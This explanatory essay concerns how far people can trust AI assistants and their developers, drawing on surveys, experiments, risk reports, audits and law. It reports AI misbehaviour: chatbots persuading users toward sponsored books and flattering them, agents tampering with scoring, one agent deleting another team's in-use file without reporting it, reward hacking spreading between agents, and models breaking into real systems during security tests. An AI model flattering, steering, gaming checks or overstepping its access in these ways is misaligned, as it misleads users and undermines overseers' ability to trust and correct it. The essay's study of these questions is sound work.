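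*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen et al., 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The university had taken a ready-made model from an outside provider and changed mainly the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's version more on average, and reported that it had better privacy and gave fewer invented answers.

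Hannig and colleagues suggest that people see a university as a benevolent provider with little financial motive. That would be a fair reason to expect fewer advertisements. The university also kept chats out of model training, so some of the extra confidence about privacy may have been justified. But the university did not build the underlying model, so its logo is no evidence of how the model behaves. The survey cannot show that the branding caused the difference, since the two chatbots differed in other ways and people may have used them for different things.

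Trust in an assistant can also come from confidence in institutions other than its developer. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products. People with more confidence in the country's governing institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT, and judged its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among those with less confidence. The sample leaned towards young students, and the results are again correlations. Confidence in regulators could be a good reason to trust an assistant if they really supervise it, but it does not show whether DeepSeek's answers are more accurate.

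### Paid recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant works for someone else. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real Kindle catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

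| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded people and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

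Persuasion was what led more people to choose sponsored books, since a chatbot that only listed those books first did little better than the search page. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed usually identified the right books, so the main problem was that the others hadn't thought to be suspicious. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less influential, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

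Labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how often they chose them. Choosing a promoted book may not have been a mistake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and a reader might like one while knowing that someone had paid to promote it. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had met a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a chatbot can steer people than of how much the steering harms them. Still, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was promoting sponsored books, so users' satisfaction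 is poor evidence that an assistant serves their interests.

An assistant harms users when it steers them towards a worse deal. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge in their instructions. The paper also tested a remedy for users, a prompt of about thirty words or word fragments that asks for a table. The strongest prompt it tried cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes a cheaper flight harder to pass over, but it will omit that flight if a travel site removes it before the model sees the list.

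Companies can also set themselves rules about advertising. Gulati and Oliver take OpenAI's announcement about advertising as a sign that it may enter ChatGPT's answers directly. A company might promise to label paid items, or to keep advertisers from influencing answers at all. Users can see whether labels appear, but they cannot tell from a conversation whether payments influence unlabelled answers. The book experiment also gives little reason to think that labels will change users' choices.

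### Flattery

An assistant can win users' trust by agreeing with them, even when that does not serve their interests. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it includes praising users, endorsing their views and giving up correct answers when they object. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its ability and moral character more. The results were similar whether people imagined the conversation or had it live. The flattery should have reduced participants' trust, because an assistant that takes the user's side regardless is not giving independent advice.

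*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In automated tests where a simulated user kept pushing wrong or alternative answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others each used one for feedback on emails.

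People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. The extra flattery gave the sycophantic versions no measurable advantage over the ordinary one, though with only about 50 people per version in each study, a small benefit could have been missed. The version used made no detectable difference to the quality of the finished emails. Participants hadn't seen the accuracy tests, and most of what they discussed had no single right answer, so they were reacting to the assistant's manner, which was the evidence they had, rather than knowingly rejecting a more accurate assistant.

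The ordinary model's own behaviour helps reconcile the two studies. On a set of questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. If ordinary assistants already flatter users, adding more flattery may gain little trust, while removing it loses some. Flattery may also stop working beyond some point. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that flattery's effect on trust depended on how different sycophantic behaviours combined.

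Sycophancy can begin as an accident. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable", and put this down to optimising for users' short-term satisfaction. But if users return more often when an assistant agrees with them, the company behind it has a reason to tolerate milder sycophancy, and a conflict of interest can develop without anyone having planned it.

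### How often agents cheat

Accidental misalignment is hardest to notice when an assistant works alone and reports back, because the user may not know how it did the work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

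The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%. The large gap between the highest and lowest rates is useful to anyone choosing a model for unsupervised work. Small differences are much less informative, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

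The results also suggest that judging an assistant by its maker is unreliable, because trust in a company does not distinguish between models that cheat at very different rates. Google's models cheated in between 8.0% of runs (Gemini 4 Neon) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as its successor.

A model that rarely cheats may still be misaligned in other respects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% on cheating but 30.7% on Gray Swan's test for dark patterns, or manipulative tactics. A travel site could also instruct the model that cheats least to favour hotels that pay it, and the model might comply fully. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents users from seeing how closely the scenarios resemble their own tasks. It also sells private evaluations to developers,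 although Faisal reports that it funds the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents it works with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A user whose assistant hands parts of a job to other agents therefore can't assume that it will cheat as rarely as it did on its own.

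## How outsiders can judge the company

Outsiders can't run a company thousands of times and count its failures, as a tester can with an assistant, so they have to judge a developer by what it publishes, what it lets them inspect and what happens when it breaks a commitment.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims and suggested ways to produce evidence for them, including outside audits, payments to people who find safety flaws, and a shared record of incidents. Such a claim can replace some trust in the developer if the claim is precise, the company publishes evidence for it, an outsider with access checks that evidence, and someone can penalise the company if the claim is false.

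Even then, as Gabriel and colleagues warned, failing to refute a claim does not prove it. An auditor checking a travel company's promise about hotel rankings might run a thousand searches and still miss the one city where the company sells the top spot.

### Anthropic's claim that risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" previously. The concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might, for example, tamper with safety research and so make a later disaster more likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents.

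Anthropic considered three kinds of misalignment separately. It argued that the misbehaviour it already knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct everywhere was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Misalignment that appeared only in certain situations was harder to rule out, but Anthropic expected little harm from it and thought its safeguards would probably stop the worst. Much of this depends on Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If they were good at it, finding no sign of hidden misalignment would be much less reassuring.

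A risk rating of "low" is hard to test. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence might still support "very low", so a critic would struggle to say what finding would refute either rating. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather outside investigators produced new evidence than checked companies' current claims.

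METR reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked from the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

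Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the same rating as METR while thinking better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. The reason for the rating matters because models keep getting more capable. If risk is low because of what today's models cannot do, the rating is a poor guide to next year's models and no evidence that training gave today's models the right aims. Like the user who trusted the polished screen, a customer who took "low" as a sign of good alignment would hold a belief that had done no harm yet but was held for the wrong reason.

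#### The same conclusion on different evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic released METR's review alongside it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate claim, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

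METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. Readers can learn from this both that the claim was probably right and that Anthropic had not shown it.

A third case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have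 been more informative.

Strictly, 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was defensible. But few readers would have guessed how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling, the point at which its own policy called for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

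| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic kept out of METR's publication | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Nothing, though it could have vetoed the whole review | Risk low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, on research speed-up | The private report and extensive other internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low, but the warning threshold plausibly crossed |

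Greater access helped METR more than it helped METR's readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the November redactions to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

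### Disclosing failures

A company can only disclose failures it has found. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

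So the prospect of an outside check exposed a failure before the outsiders had read anything. Anthropic's risk report contained another late discovery. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that guard against misuse. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months and led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating.

Companies also choose how to describe their failures. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. In its September assessment, however, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company walked the letter back and that its chief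 executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. The number is hard to interpret because a company might publish more cases if its agents behave worse, if it searches harder or if it is more candid. A rival that publishes none may not have looked for any.

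Outsiders can judge a company better when its incident reports give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the first warning to those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". To judge OpenAI, an outsider would need to know when the company itself found out. If it took three months to notice, it lacked competence at monitoring its agents, but if it noticed early and kept quiet, the problem was its alignment with the people affected.

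METR's investigation of another OpenAI incident came closer to what Cotra wants. Hundreds of the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published its findings with an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can now interpret the incident about as well as she can.

### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies by how much they disclose. For its 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one satisfied. The indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

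A high score means that outsiders have more information for judging the company, but that information may be unfavorable. A travel company could earn points by explaining exactly how hotels pay for placement while still steering customers toward the hotels that pay. A careful company might score badly because it keeps its methods secret. A company can also satisfy an indicator with a statement that nobody has checked, which completes only the first two of the four steps.

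### What three state laws require

The remaining step, a penalty, requires someone with power over the company. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law applies mainly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

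Anthropic's "low" rating is the kind of statement this rule covers. But the attorney general would have to show that the rating was materially false or misleading, which is hard to do when it is vague and an outside reviewer agrees with it. Precise claims expose a company to more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That requirement starts in 2028,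 and until then none of the three laws requires annual independent audits.

These laws have two large gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and events that reveal a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in with minor effects, like the one in Australia, could fall outside it. The laws also don't cover the holiday assistant, because a bad hotel recommendation is not a catastrophe. Users who want to know whose interests an assistant serves must rely on ordinary consumer law on deceptive practices.

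A company also writes the framework it must follow. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had adopted a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Calvin also objected that the latest version of the main policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. They may be, but a promise the company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient is weak evidence of what the company will do then.

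Amodei answered more broadly that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular and putting strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models. Sacrifices are better evidence of motives than published principles, because a company that cared only about revenue would be less likely to make them. But a company might also make them for other reasons, such as reputation, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

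### Low trust and well-placed trust

Many people do not trust companies to use AI responsibly. In a 2025 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 31% of American adults said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, up from 21% in 2023. The question was about businesses in general, so the results are only a rough guide to what people think of AI developers.

Such figures don't show whether people's caution is healthy, because calibration depends on how trust compares with trustworthiness, and a survey measures only trust. Someone who distrusts every developer equally will be right about the bad ones and wrong about any good ones, and will have no reason to prefer one to another. The rise from 21% to 31% is also ambiguous, because the survey did not measure whether businesses had become more responsible. A better test would track people's trust in particular companies to check whether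 it fell after a concealed failure and rose after a good audit.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not more trust. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), a series of BBC lectures, O'Neill questioned whether transparency achieves this. Openness ends secrecy, but deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and openness need not reduce deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write more evasively. Publishing also gives the public more material without the means to assess it, and people need to be able to question what they read to place trust well.

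The two versions of Anthropic's report closely fit this worry. The company was more open about its uncertainty in the version that fewer people would see, and few customers will read 186 pages anyway. O'Neill's argument is strongest against disclosure made directly to the public. It is weaker where a specialist can examine the evidence and ask questions, as METR did when it found the missing survey answer, though ordinary users then depend on the specialist.

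### Trusting the auditor

The other main objection is to that dependence, since users who cannot judge the company may be no better at judging its auditor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

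People also move between AI developers and the groups that evaluate them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic to join METR, believing that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety. A former employee knows where to look for problems and may be harder to mislead. But old friendships could make that person more lenient, and a résumé doesn't show which effect is larger.

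METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. In October it published serious criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed, disclosed that veto power, and said it had changed no conclusions during the company's review. Still, readers see only the published reviews, and a company that allowed that criticism might not allow a finding that its models were dangerous.

Access has improved since then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that six people from METR have begun using its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Amodei has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and that difference matters to Gyges.

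Cotra answers the auditor problem by reducing what people have to take on trust. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists must still trust them not to lie, but can check their judgement and learn which evaluators are too friendly. This is a good answer to the regress, because believing an evaluator's account of what they saw takes much less trust than accepting their verdict on a whole company. The November redactions show how easily it can fail. When a company has removed most of the best evidence, outsiders must again trust the evaluator's judgement as well as their honesty.

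Liability works even when the evidence stays private, because it gives the auditor something to lose. Financial auditors can face lawsuits and lose their licences. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron despite these risks, and Enron's investors lost their money before the scandal destroyed the auditing firm in 2002. But the risks gave every other auditor a reason to look harder. METR, which examines Anthropic by agreement, mainly risks its reputation. From 2028, the Illinois law will require the large developers it covers to have an auditor, though they may still be able to replace one they dislike.
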